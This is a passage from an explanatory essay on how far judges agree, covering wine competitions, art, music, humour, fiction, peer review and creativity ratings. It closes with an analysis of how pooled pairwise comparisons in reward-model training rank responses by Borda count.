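These differences confuse shoppers, but they would rarely cause a wine that wins Gold at one competition to win nothing at another. The lowest score that earns Gold at any of the five is 88, which qualifies a wine for at least Bronze at all the others. Mundus Vini and the Brussels competition cap medals at 30% of entries, so a wine near the bottom of the Silver range could still get no medal there. But for most wines to go from Gold to no award, the panels have to score them differently. These are not the 13 competitions that Hodgson studied, whose cut-offs may have varied more.

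### Wine judges compared with other professionals

In *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, Ashton (2012) compared the wine studies with research on medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management and meteorology. Wine judges averaged 0.50 for repeatability and 0.34 for agreement with each other, the two figures used earlier to divide the variance. In every field, people agreed with themselves more than with each other. On average, wine judges scored substantially lower than people in the other fields on both measures, and Ashton found little reason to regard experienced wine judges as experts.

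On agreement with each other, however, wine judges are close to clinical psychologists, whose average was 0.37. At these levels, two psychologists would put two patients in the same order about 62% of the time, and two wine judges would do the same with two wines about 61% of the time. Few people conclude that clinical psychologists are not experts, though Ashton's criteria may imply that they aren't. Ashton also found that individuals varied greatly in every field, so a field's average is a poor guide to any one person in it.

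This kind of comparison needs care because an auditor can look at the same accounts twice and find them unchanged, while wine warms up and loses alcohol as it stands, and the taster's palate tires. Some of a judge's apparent inconsistency may therefore be a real change in what she is tasting. Measured agreement also depends on how varied the cases are, and nobody knows whether a typical flight of wines is as varied as a typical set of patients.

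Ashton treats repeatability and agreement as two requirements of expertise. The case for requiring repeatability is strong, because if a judge gives the same wine Bronze and then Gold in one flight, it is hard to think of a theory of taste on which both verdicts are right. Agreement is a reasonable requirement only if judges should be applying the same standard, and in practice they don't. Bodington reports that when judges talk after a tasting, they find that one gave priority to typicity (how well a wine represents its grape and region), another to quality, and a third to whether they liked it. Several had guessed the price and marked accordingly. These judges disagreed partly because they were answering different questions, and clearer instructions might remove some of the disagreement.

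### How much skill the scores contain

The ratings are still not random. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) plots the correlations between pairs of judges at the 2019 State Fair and finds most of them between 0.3 and 0.7, a range mostly above Ashton's average of 0.34. At a correlation of 0.3, two judges would put two wines in the same order about 60% of the time, and at 0.7, about 75%.

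These results may also slightly overstate how much the judges agree. The State Fair's forms list each wine's grape, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar, and Bodington thinks it debatable whether such a tasting counts as blind. Judges who share a low opinion of sweet wines could agree about one before tasting it.

Some judges agree with their peers much more than others do. *Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) examined 54 judges who scored 2,811 wines at a commercial competition, and measured how well each judge's scores fit with those of the others. Most judges showed a strong positive correlation, but about 10% gave scores that were indistinguishable from random numbers. Bodington later argued that competitions should give such judges no influence over the results.

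That conclusion is too strong for this evidence because, without repeated servings, which Bodington says are very rare in competitions, a careless judge looks the same as one with a steady but unusual palate. An AI developer who drops an annotator for disagreeing with everyone else likewise risks losing a minority taste.

It is also disputed whether consistent judges stay consistent from year to year. About 10% of judges passed Hodgson's test, but that does not show they were better than the rest. If every judge had the same one-in-ten chance of passing, about 10% would pass each year, but they would mostly be different people. To address this, Hodgson and Cao designed a test in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2013) that allows for different degrees of similarity between a judge's awards to the same wine, and calculated the probability of passing each version by luck. When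 they applied it to results from a major competition, few judges passed. Many of those who failed had vast experience in the wine industry, so choosing judges by their careers would not have screened out the inconsistent ones.

Evidence that consistency carries over from one wine to another is mixed. For *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine*, members of the American Association of Wine Economists blind-tasted three glasses of one Sauvignon Blanc and three of one Pinotage, a South African red. They also tasted five other wines of each grape once. People who scored the repeated Sauvignon Blanc reliably were mostly reliable on the other Sauvignon Blancs too, but the connection was minimal for Pinotage. These results suggest that passing a test with one kind of wine is weak evidence that someone can judge another reliably.

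### Errors that organisers could avoid

Part of judges' inconsistency comes from how competitions are run. Many ask judges to taste and score each wine in turn, without going back. Experiments in the 1950s found that tasters favoured the wines they tried first, and Bodington cites a 2009 study in which knowledgeable tasters were more likely than novices to be swayed by a wine's place at the beginning or end of the sequence. If the three glasses from one bottle are at different points in a flight, this bias adds occasion noise to a judge's scores. Organisers could reduce its effect on the results by giving each judge the wines in a different order.

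Judges' expectations also affect their scores. In an experiment by Ashton, described by Bodington, judges scored New Jersey wines higher when they believed the wines came from California, and Californian wines lower when they believed they came from New Jersey. In *Country of origin as bias inducer in experts wine judgments*, Depetris Chauvin (2024) studied the same kind of bias among professional wine traders. Unlike the effects of serving order, a shared prejudice about New Jersey would make judges agree more, so hiding the wines' origin could lower a panel's agreement while improving its verdicts.

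Medal thresholds also distort the scores. The OIV's rules set Bronze at 80 points, Silver at 85 and Gold at 90. In 8,400 scores given under these rules, Bodington and a colleague found clusters just below the cut-offs. Presumably some judges first decide that a wine doesn't deserve a particular medal and then choose a number to match. If so, the scores reflect decisions about medals, and the difference between 89 and 90 means much more than that between 87 and 88. Judges have also told Bodington that officials asked them to award more Golds to keep entrants happy.

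De Nicolò and Dubois calculated how far apart two wines' average scores must be for the difference to be statistically significant. They used the 2022 scores of 124 dry whites and 340 dry reds at Citadelles du Vin, a French competition with juries of five. The smallest significant difference was about 2 points, ranging from 1.4 to 2.7 depending on the jury. They chose the most lenient of the usual tests, so a stricter one would require a bigger difference. A wine that a jury scores 91 is therefore not reliably better than one it scores 89.5, though only the first would win Gold at a competition with a cut-off of 90.

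They also adjusted the scores for harsh and lenient judges and for differences between juries. When they gave medals to the top quarter of the white wines, the adjustment replaced 8 of the 31 winners. The order of the reds changed even more. But each jury had tasted different wines, and the adjustment assumes that the juries received equally good ones. If a jury happened to get an excellent set, some of its wines would lose medals they should have kept. Sending a few of the same wines to every jury would show how far the juries themselves differ, but it would require some extra tasting.

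How a competition treats judges' scores seems to matter more than who the judges are. In *Factors explaining differences in wine experts' ratings*, Livat, Remaud and Fernández-Olmos (2024) tested whether scores varied with a judge's gender, credentials, occupation and fellow judges. Their data covered 91 judges and 18,224 scores from the 2022 International Wine and Spirit Competition, and women scored more strictly than men, according to Winedrinker's *Women Judge Wine More Stringently*. The researchers compared scores for the same wine, so that judges would not look harsh just because they were given poor wines. Organisers can correct for differences in strictness if the judges have tasted comparable wines.

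In an informal trial at Mundus Vini in 2019, the organiser seated judges at separate tables by age and sex. The organiser told Wine Business International, in *Does cultural background influence wine judging?*, that the tables gave the same wines very similar scores. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because researchers with 18,224 scores can detect a gap too small to notice when comparing tables. A table's score also averages out the disagreements among its judges.

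### Agreement about bad wine

Hodgson found in 2008 that judges at the State Fair were more consistent about the wines they disliked than about the ones they liked. This fits with how tasters train. They learn to recognise defects, such as the smell of vinegar, which are either present or not. Gawel and Godden note that this training doesn't guarantee that experts will give the same weight to a wine's various qualities. Two judges can therefore agree that a wine is spoiled but disagree about which of two sound wines is better.

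Bodington's version of this idea, which he calls the vinegar axiom, is that even a poor judge can spot a very flawed wine and will then agree with the good judges. He supports it with a thought experiment in which one glass contains pure vinegar. Real entries are seldom that bad, so the axiom by itself doesn't establish how bad a wine must be before judges start to agree.

White wines at the Citadelles du Vin competition averaged 87.25 points. The best scored 94.2 and the worst 71.8, more than twice as far from the average. One hostile judge could not have produced the 71.8 alone, because even if one of the five gave the lowest possible score of 40, the other four must have averaged under 80. The reds were similarly lopsided, with an average of 87.1, a best score of 95.0 and a worst of 74.8. The scale stops at 100, so scores have less room to rise above the average than to fall below it,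 which probably explains some of the difference.

Measuring consistency in medals can also make judges look more consistent about low-scoring wines than they are. On the OIV scale, Silver is five points wide, but "no award" covers everything below 80. A judge who gives the same wine 62, 70 and 78 has given it "no award" each time, although her scores are further apart than those of a judge who wavers between Silver and Gold. The medal result may be enough for a competition, or for a developer who only wants to screen out hopeless stories, but it doesn't show precise agreement about how bad the wine is.

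Judges also don't always agree on what counts as a fault. Scores at Mundus Vini were close except for wines affected by Brettanomyces, a yeast that can give wine a smell of leather or farmyard. Older judges penalised these wines much more heavily than younger judges did. The organiser wasn't sure whether this was because the older judges had the experience to recognise the yeast or because the younger judges were more open to the taste.

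## How far judges agree on art, music, writing and research

Few studies of art, writing or research have judges score the same work twice, so most can't separate private taste from occasion noise, the variation in a judge's scores for the same work from one time to the next. Some studies also mix very good work with very bad, which makes it easier for judges to agree.

### Pictures

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains*, found that people largely shared preferences for images of faces and landscapes but differed strongly in their preferences for artworks and for the outsides and insides of buildings. In a second experiment, one group judged both landscapes and the outsides of buildings and agreed more about the landscapes. Their ratings were equally reliable for both, so the extra disagreement about buildings seems to reflect individual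 taste rather than carelessness.

*Beautiful nature* (2018), from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, describes a second way the researchers measured preference, in which people pressed keys rapidly to keep an image on the screen. Shared taste was again highest for faces, followed by landscapes. The institute goes too far when it adds that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite. That would require opposed tastes, whereas very little shared taste means only that one person's favourite is a poor guide to another's.

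Leder and colleagues tested whether people whose tastes in art differ still know what others like. Using the abstract artworks and male faces described earlier, they told half of their 95 participants to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as people in general would. The average ratings from the two halves correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for art, although both sets of art averages were reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.92. Participants guessing general taste in art also agreed with one another hardly more than those stating their own, with the variances implying an agreement of 0.21 and 0.19 respectively. The corresponding figures for faces were 0.57 and 0.50.

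These non-experts got about 35% of the answers right on a short test of art knowledge, and curators might predict one another's opinions better.

### Who painted it

Who painted a picture is a question of fact, as with the unsigned panel discussed earlier, but experts do reverse one another's answers. The Rembrandt Research Project, which a group of Dutch art historians started in 1968, sorted paintings into A for genuine works, B for undecided cases and C for rejected works. It later dropped these categories. In the project's final volume, published in 2014, Ernst van de Wetering reattributed about 70 paintings to Rembrandt, including some that the project had rejected, so at least one of the two verdicts on each of those rejected paintings must be wrong.

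AI has not ended disagreement over who painted a work. In 2023, two analyses reached opposite conclusions about the de Brécy Tondo, a round painting of the Madonna and Child. Researchers at the universities of Bradford and Nottingham used face-matching software to compare it with Raphael's Sistine Madonna. The University of Bradford's *Mystery portrait is undoubtedly Raphael masterpiece according to new scientific analysis* reported their conclusion. Art Recognition, a company that uses AI to authenticate paintings, then ran its own system and estimated an 85% probability that Raphael did not paint the Tondo. The Art Newspaper (2023) reported that curators and connoisseurs were asking whether AI could be useful to art historians at all.

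The two numbers measure different things. According to Art Recognition's *Raphael*, Bradford used a system trained on sets of faces and reported a 95% resemblance between the two Madonnas. But the face in a good copy of a Raphael would also match closely. Suppose that, before the test, there was a 10% chance that Raphael painted the Tondo, and that a genuine Raphael would match this closely 95% of the time and a careful copy 90% of the time. The match would then raise the chance from 10% to about 10.5%. Bradford also cited a pigment analysis that dated the painting to the Renaissance, which is evidence against a modern forgery but not against a work by a pupil or an early copyist.

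Art Recognition's 85% is at least a probability about the relevant question, which is who painted the picture. How far it can be trusted depends on how often the system has correctly attributed comparable paintings by known artists, and on whether those paintings included copies by people in Raphael's circle.

### Music

Performance order can bias the results of a music competition because the whole jury hears the performers in the same order. A wine competition can avoid this problem by pouring the wines in a different order for each judge. The economists Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours (2003) studied the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels, where the finalists draw lots for when they play. The order and timing of their performances helped to predict the final ranking, and the pianists who played first tended to do worse. Since the order is drawn at random, part of the ranking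 must reflect something other than ability.

An error that all the jurors share makes them look more united, as with the prejudice about New Jersey wines. The error also has lasting effects, because Ginsburgh and van Ours found that a high ranking brought later success, including the part of the ranking that was due to a lucky draw.

Reputation can also push judges toward agreement, and blind tests of violins remove its influence. In 2012, Claudia Fritz and colleagues had 21 experienced violinists try three new violins and three old ones by Stradivari and Guarneri, while wearing goggles that hid the instruments. The violinists liked a new violin most and a Stradivari least, and most could not tell whether their favourite was old or new. In a later test, six of ten well-known soloists chose a new violin over any of the old ones.

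In other experiments, some of the same researchers asked violinists to rank instruments more than once. The players were fairly consistent with themselves but differed considerably from one another, which suggests that the differences reflect individual preferences rather than noise. Some of these differences may not be matters of taste, however, because a violin responds differently to different players. Two violinists who disagree about an instrument may both be describing it accurately.

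### Jokes

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) collected published figures on human agreement about criteria for judging jokes, stories, news and research, for an experiment on how well concepts can be put into words. The larger of its two sets had relevant measurements for 679 criteria. Agreement was low (below 0.40) for 53% of these, moderate for 43% and high (0.80 or more) for 4%. These percentages are less reliable than they look, because 131 of the 357 low results come from a single study of short stories, and many of the others come from studies that rated a whole joke or manuscript rather than the criterion in question.

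In studies of humour, people agree quite well on a joke's type and target, but much less on how good it is. Three trained coders who marked whether television scenes contained absurd humour had an alpha of 0.82, and annotators who identified the targets of dark-humour memes had a kappa of 0.72. When 20 people rated each of 10,000 short texts, alpha was 0.12 for how funny the texts were. It was 0.52 for how offensive they were, which resembles the finding that wine judges are more consistent about wines they dislike.

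Professionals agree somewhat more. When seven joke writers rated how funny 80 texts were, their ratings had an alpha of 0.40. But when three comedians rated the originality of 240 jokes, the kappa was only 0.19, and readers' overall scores for screenplays had an intraclass correlation between 0.29 and 0.37.

Training may explain part of the gap between describing and evaluating. Spangher and colleagues point out that nearly all the high figures come from coders who had practised with a fixed set of definitions. Untrained people agree far less about the same things, including whether a remark is sarcastic and whom a satirist is mocking. Coders could presumably learn a shared definition of "funny" too, but their agreement would then show that they had learned the definition, and might be weak evidence of whether anyone laughs.

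### Stories by people and by machines

The short-story study, *Art or Artifice?* (2023), compared 12 stories from *The New Yorker* with stories of similar length that three AI models of the time wrote from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Ten experts, including university teachers of creative writing, literary agents and trained writers, read the stories without being told who had written them. Three experts judged each story on 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels earned.

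Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that allows for more than two judges, averaged 0.41. It was lowest, at 0.27, for whether the story holds together and for its balance of scene and summary, and highest, at 0.66, for originality of theme and for whether the story works on more than one level of meaning. The experts agreed more about how many tests a story had passed in total, with a correlation of 0.69 between their counts.

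Nearly all of this agreement could come from the gulf between the magazine's stories and the machines'. The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests on average, while the three models' stories passed 9%, 28% and 30%. Suppose that an expert's verdict depended only on which of these four sources a story came from. Any *New Yorker* story would then have the same 89% chance of passing the test for levels of meaning, and any GPT-4 story the same 11% chance. Kappa for each test would be:

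kappa = variance of the four pass rates / (p × (1 − p))

where p is the overall pass rate. This gives 0.65 for levels of meaning, where the actual kappa was 0.66, and 0.28 for holding together, where it was 0.27. Across all 14 tests the average is about 0.40, compared with the actual 0.41.

So experts who agreed only on the average quality of the four sources would have produced similar figures. This calculation is rough because there were only 12 stories from each source. For originality of theme, one of the exceptions, agreement on the sources alone would give 0.43, well below the actual 0.66, so the experts probably did agree on how original the themes of particular stories were. But the average kappa of 0.41 is weak evidence that they would agree on which of two *New Yorker* stories, or two stories by the same model, was better.

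The same caution applies to *The Unlikely Duel* (2024), which reports a weighted kappa of 0.48 between raters of stories written by people and by a range of AI models, and calls that good for such a subjective task. The open models were clearly worse than the commercial ones, so the raters again had large differences in quality to agree on.

*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) comes closer to the situation of a developer choosing between outputs of a single model, because all 100 pieces its three raters scored were AI-written. The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.23 for craft, 0.20 for structure, 0.08 for characterisation and 0.04 for originality. Their craft scores matched exactly 39% of the time and differed by 0.84 points on average.

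The scores still contained some information. The pieces came in pairs, one written from complete instructions and the other from instructions given in instalments. The piece written from complete instructions had the higher average craft score in 34 of the 50 pairs and the lower in 10. An automated judge's craft scores also correlated at 0.62 with the average of the three raters' scores, close to the maximum of about 0.69 implied by the raters' alpha of 0.23.

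For originality, the automated judge's correlation of 0.44 is higher than the implied limit of 0.32. Chance may explain this, since the correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.27. The raters may also have differed mainly in severity. Alpha counts one rater's consistently lower scores as disagreement, but if the same three people rated every piece, those lower scores don't change how the averages rank the pieces.

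### Trained and untrained readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 experts and 516 ordinary readers to compare pairs of passages imitating well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The experts came from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, and the ordinary readers were college-educated and recruited online. In each pair, a trained writer wrote one passage and an AI model wrote the other, each up to 450 words long. Participants chose the better passage without knowing which was which.

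At first the models had only instructions and examples to work from. Trained readers' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.41 on writing quality and 0.58 on which passage was closer to the author's style. General readers' kappa was 0.08 on quality and 0.10 on style.

The two groups also had opposite preferences. On quality, the trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. The paper's odds ratios, 0.13 and 1.82, make these preferences look stronger. Each ratio divides the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's odds, which squares the ordinary odds when there are only two passages. The trained readers therefore preferred human writing by nearly three to one, not eightfold as the paper describes.

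The researchers then gave ChatGPT further training on each author's complete works, and both groups preferred the AI passages. When judging quality, the trained readers chose them 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The trained readers' kappa rose to 0.67, but the general readers' reached only 0.12. In this round, the trained readers must have largely agreed about which particular passages were better. A shared dislike of AI prose can't explain their agreement, since they chose the AI passages more often than not.

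This is some of the best evidence that qualified judges of fiction share a standard, but that standard may be narrow. The trained readers came from similar programmes and had also written the human passages, though nobody judged their own. Editors of thrillers, or writers trained in another country, might agree with one another just as closely but prefer different passages.

Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected general readers to agree less because their tastes vary. That may be right, but a kappa of 0.08 would also result if many of them read in a hurry. They leaned towards the AI passages overall, which shows only that they weren't choosing entirely at random.

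### Research papers

Reviewers of research papers agree about as little as judges of wine. Spangher and colleagues report that Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) combined 48 studies of journal peer review and found an average kappa of 0.17 and an average intraclass correlation of 0.34, which equals the average agreement among wine judges. Another study included 5,881 reviews from one general medical journal, where kappa was 0.11 for whether to reject a paper.

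Some of this disagreement is deliberate. An editor may send a paper to one reviewer who knows the statistics and another who knows the disease, hoping they will notice different things. Authors and editors also remove much of the weakest work before any reviewer sees it, which lowers agreement just as judging only a shortlist does.

Conferences offer a better test because they can repeat the whole decision. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two separate committees consider the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed on 26% of them. They were accepting about 22.5% of papers, and two committees that picked that many at random would have disagreed on 35%, so kappa was about 0.26. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed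 on 23%.

The low figure is more striking than it would be for two individual reviewers, because each committee's decision drew on several reviews and some discussion. The committees could still have agreed about the clearly good and clearly bad papers and differed over a large middle group. Luck would then have played a large part in the acceptance of papers near the threshold, but not in the rejection of those at the bottom.

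Research papers can contain known errors, unlike most of the other work in this section. In a 1998 experiment, 203 reviewers read a fictitious manuscript in which the researchers had planted mistakes. 68% failed to notice that its conclusions were unsupported, so the majority view on that point was wrong. Even mathematicians can disagree about whether an argument is correct. In a 2013 study, 109 of them split over whether a single elementary proof was valid.

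### Business ideas

Business ideas have no such planted answers, and the experts who judge them may agree even less. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), experts scored about 300 AI-written product ideas, each based on a patent. For ideas in language technology, alpha ranged from −0.23 for whether customers need the product to 0.48 for market size. For ideas in materials chemistry, it ranged from −0.28 for technical validity to 0.46 for innovativeness. Negative values mean the experts agreed less than they would by chance.

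The scoring procedure probably lowered these figures. Experts scored an idea's market only if they found the idea specific enough, and its innovativeness only if they also found it technically plausible. These filters save experts' time, but they remove weak ideas that the experts might have agreed on.

Hirota and colleagues conclude that experts agree better on which ideas are above average than on exact scores. They listed the ideas that each of two experts scored above their own median, then divided the number of ideas on both lists by the number on at least one. Two experts who each picked half of the ideas at random would get about 0.33 on this measure, because on average they would share a quarter of the ideas and leave out another quarter (0.25 / 0.75). Several of the reported values, such as 0.33, 0.42 and 0.43, are close to that, although at least one reaches 0.71. If tied scores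 left fewer than half the ideas above the median, the chance level would be lower and the case for agreement somewhat stronger.

There is better evidence that the experts' scoring was not merely erratic. An AI judge usually came closer to an expert's scores when it had examples of that expert's earlier scoring than when it had other experts' examples. Some of the improvement could come simply from learning that one expert marks harshly, but either way, each expert's scoring had stable features that the others' did not share.

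### Why creativity research reports high agreement

Psychologists who study creativity often report much better agreement than this suggests. Many of them use the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. She defined a product as creative to the extent that people familiar with the field independently agree that it is. The judges get no training and no list of criteria. Each judge sees the products in a different random order and rates them against one another rather than against the best work in the field.

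Reported reliabilities are commonly above 0.70, but they usually describe the average rating of a whole panel. In a 2008 study that used the technique, ten poets rated the creativity of 205 poems, and their pooled ratings had a reliability of 0.83. By the formula for Cronbach's alpha, that implies an average correlation of about 0.33 between pairs of poets, nearly the same as the figure for wine judges.

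With larger panels, the gap between the reliability of the average rating and that of a single judge's rating can be even wider. When 66 listeners rated how sarcastic some synthetic speech sounded, the intraclass correlation was 0.92 for their average and 0.15 for a single listener. Another study reports intraclass correlations between 0.86 and 0.97 for how authentic stand-up comedians seemed to an audience. Spangher and colleagues suspect that these are for averages over as many as 158 viewers. If all 158 contributed, the correlation for a single viewer would be only 0.04 to 0.17.

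Averaging explains only part of the agreement. In a 2004 study, 13 experts rated the creativity of students' writing, and correlations between pairs of experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.79. They probably agreed this closely because students' work ranges from very poor to accomplished, much like the mixture of *New Yorker* stories and early AI fiction. As with the wines, removing the weakest work would lower agreement. On a shortlist with a quarter of the shared variance, a correlation of 0.70 would fall to 0.37.

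The technique's choice of judges also favours agreement, because people who know a field have often learned what to value from the same teachers and admired works. Under Amabile's definition this is an advantage, since the field sets the standard, much as qualified critics do for Hume. But the definition also means that a field cannot be wrong about a strange new work, because any product that the appropriate observers agree is uncreative is uncreative by definition. Published agreement figures may also be higher than typical ones, because researchers have less reason to publish a study whose judges disagree, which by the technique's own rules has failed to measure creativity.

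### The figures side by side

| What people judged | Judges | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of faces | 95 students | Correlation between pairs | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| Liking for abstract art | The same students | Correlation between pairs | About 0.20 |
| How funny short texts are | 20 raters per text | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.12 |
| How funny short texts are | 7 joke writers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 |
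| Originality of jokes | 3 comedians | Kappa | 0.19 |
| Screenplays | Script readers | Intraclass correlation | 0.29 to 0.37 |
| *New Yorker* and AI stories, single craft tests | 3 experts per story | Fleiss' kappa | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| The same stories, number of tests passed | 3 experts per story | Correlation | 0.69 |
| AI-written pieces, craft | 3 raters | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.23 |
| AI-written pieces, originality | 3 raters | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.04 |
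| Human and AI passages, quality | 28 trained readers | Kappa | 0.41 and 0.67 |
| Human and AI passages, quality | 516 general readers | Kappa | 0.08 and 0.12 |
| Journal manuscripts | Reviewers in 48 studies | Kappa | 0.17 |
| Journal manuscripts | Reviewers in 48 studies | Intraclass correlation | 0.34 |
| Conference papers, 2014 | 2 committees | Kappa | About 0.26 |
| Creativity of poems | 10 poets | Reliability of the panel's average | 0.83 |
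| Creativity of students' writing | 13 experts | Correlation between pairs | 0.66 to 0.79 |

The safest comparisons are between rows from the same study, such as faces with abstract art or trained readers with general ones, because they share a method and either the judges or the items. Comparisons across studies are much weaker, because the statistics treat chance and severity differently and the poets' 0.83 is for a whole panel.

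No conversion can correct for differences in how much the judged items vary in quality. The experts on students' writing may be no better at judging than the raters of AI-written pieces, which were much more similar in quality. Testing this would require giving both groups the same items.

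## What combining judges recovers and what it hides

Averaging several judges' scores removes much of their occasion noise. For *Evaluation of Wine Quality Using a Small-Panel Hedonic Scaling Method* (1997), Lawless and colleagues had six people taste the same wines more than once. A single taster's scores correlated at 0.53 on average between tastings, while the panel's average scores correlated at 0.90.

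### What happens as a panel grows

Averaging improves scores because it shrinks the variance that judges don't share. If we leave out severity and scale the total variance to 1, it consists of a shared part c, private taste p and occasion noise e, so c + p + e = 1. When n judges average their scores, the shared part stays at c because all of them have it. Their private tastes and noise partly cancel out, which reduces those variances to p/n and e/n.

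If the same panel scores the items again, the noise is new but the judges bring the same tastes. A separate panel brings new tastes too. The two sets of averages therefore correlate as follows (the formula for a separate panel is the one for Cronbach's alpha, rewritten):

same panel again = (c + p/n) / (c + (p + e)/n)

separate panel = c / (c + (p + e)/n)

The table applies these formulas to the wine shares worked out earlier (0.34, 0.16 and 0.50) and to the shares for the abstract art that Leder and colleagues' students rated (about 0.19, 0.55 and 0.27).

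| Judges | Wine, same panel again | Wine, separate panel | Art, same panel again | Art, separate panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Six students rating art would repeat their own ratings more consistently than six wine judges would, but another six students would agree with them much less. A developer who always hires the same six editors, and checks them by asking them twice, could easily mistake their taste for that of editors in general.

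The average scores of the panel that Lawless and colleagues studied correlated at 0.90, slightly higher than the formula allows. A repeatability of 0.53 leaves 0.47 for noise, so even if the six tasters had identical tastes, their averages should correlate at no more than about 0.87. The difference may be luck, or the steadier tasters may have spread their scores more widely and so had more influence on the average. Such a high correlation still suggests that these six shared most of their stable taste.

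Both correlations approach 1 as the panel grows, whether or not the panel is right. Suppose half of the shared variance in the wine scores came from a common preference for dark wines, unrelated to quality. One judge's scores would then correlate with true quality at 0.41, and the average of six judges at 0.61. Adding more judges could never raise the correlation above 0.71, because each new judge would have the same preference.

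AI judges make large panels cheap, but they may share more errors than people do. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) uses riddles from many cultures that have accepted answers, so mistakes in marking can be counted, and it reports that its AI judges shared about two thirds of their errors. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), nine AI models agreed with one another more closely than human raters did on nine of ten questions about a set of comments, such as how insulting each one was. On whether a comment was hate speech, the models' alpha was 0.86 and the humans' was 0.66. Yet the models matched the typical human answer least well on this question, with an average kappa of 0.70.

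### How pooled comparisons choose a winner

An average score is easy to interpret, but pairwise comparisons can produce a more surprising result. Suppose a large pool of editors compares three stories, X, Y and Z. Of these editors, 55% rank X first, Z second and Y last, and the other 45% rank Z first, Y second and X last. The table shows how often the story in each row beats the story in each column.

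| Story | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Y | 45% | – | 0% | 22.5% |
| Z | 45% | 100% | – | 72.5% |

A majority of the editors prefer X to each of the other two stories. But if the developer samples every pair equally often and fits a Bradley-Terry reward model, Z gets the highest reward. The best-fitting rewards put Z 0.53 above X, and X 0.99 above Y. Under these rewards, X has a 37% chance of beating Z, although 55% of the editors prefer X to Z.

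Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this kind of training always ranks responses by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count.

A short proof appears in a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If the model predicts fewer wins for a story than it actually had, raising that story's reward improves the fit. At the best fit, predicted and actual wins must therefore match for every story. A story with a higher reward also has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, and so a higher predicted win rate overall. Since the predicted rates equal the actual ones, the rewards put the stories in the order of their actual win rates. (The proof counts a story's comparison with itself as half a win.)

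The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable reward for each response. A real reward model has to score all responses with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this constraint can lead a model to rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

### Whether Z deserves to win

There is a good case for Z, since no editor ranks it last, while 45% rank X last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, and report the standard criticism that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. Broad acceptability seems a sensible aim for an assistant that summarises emails, but a developer who wants good fiction has more reason to worry about blandness.

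Comparisons alone can't determine whether X or Z is better because they don't record how strongly the editors prefer one to the other. Suppose the 55% would give X 8 out of ten and Z 7, and the 45% would give X 2 and Z 8. X then averages 5.3 and Z 7.45. But if the 55% would give X 10 and Z 5, and the 45% would give X 5 and Z 6, X averages 7.75 and Z 5.45. Every editor makes the same choice between X and Z in both cases.

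Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the averages from anonymous comparisons. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about grants for poor students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave out the grants, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the minority a great deal. Fitting the rewards to scores instead of comparisons would recover the averages, provided that an 8 means the same thing to every editor.

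Z's victory also depends on Y, a story every editor considers worse than Z. If the editors compare only X and Z, X wins by 55% to 45%. Z takes the lead once Y makes up more than a tenth of the stories drawn for comparison. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the ranking depends on which responses people compare.

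The same researchers found this sensitivity in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. They estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each answer. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was each group's second or third choice, and a small change in the sampling put a different answer first. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. They chose this question to illustrate the problem, but they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

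AI-written responses are especially prone to this distortion because a model often produces many versions of one idea. If it writes twenty variations on Y, they can move Z above X even though no editor has changed her mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. Someone still has to define "close", and two stories with the same plot may differ in everything an editor cares about.

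Shirali and colleagues also show how the Borda count can promote mediocrity. In their example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries rank first, although long and short ones have higher average rewards. Medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons, but Halpern and colleagues point out that further training can turn a small gap in reward into a large change in how a model writes.

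### Other ways to count the votes

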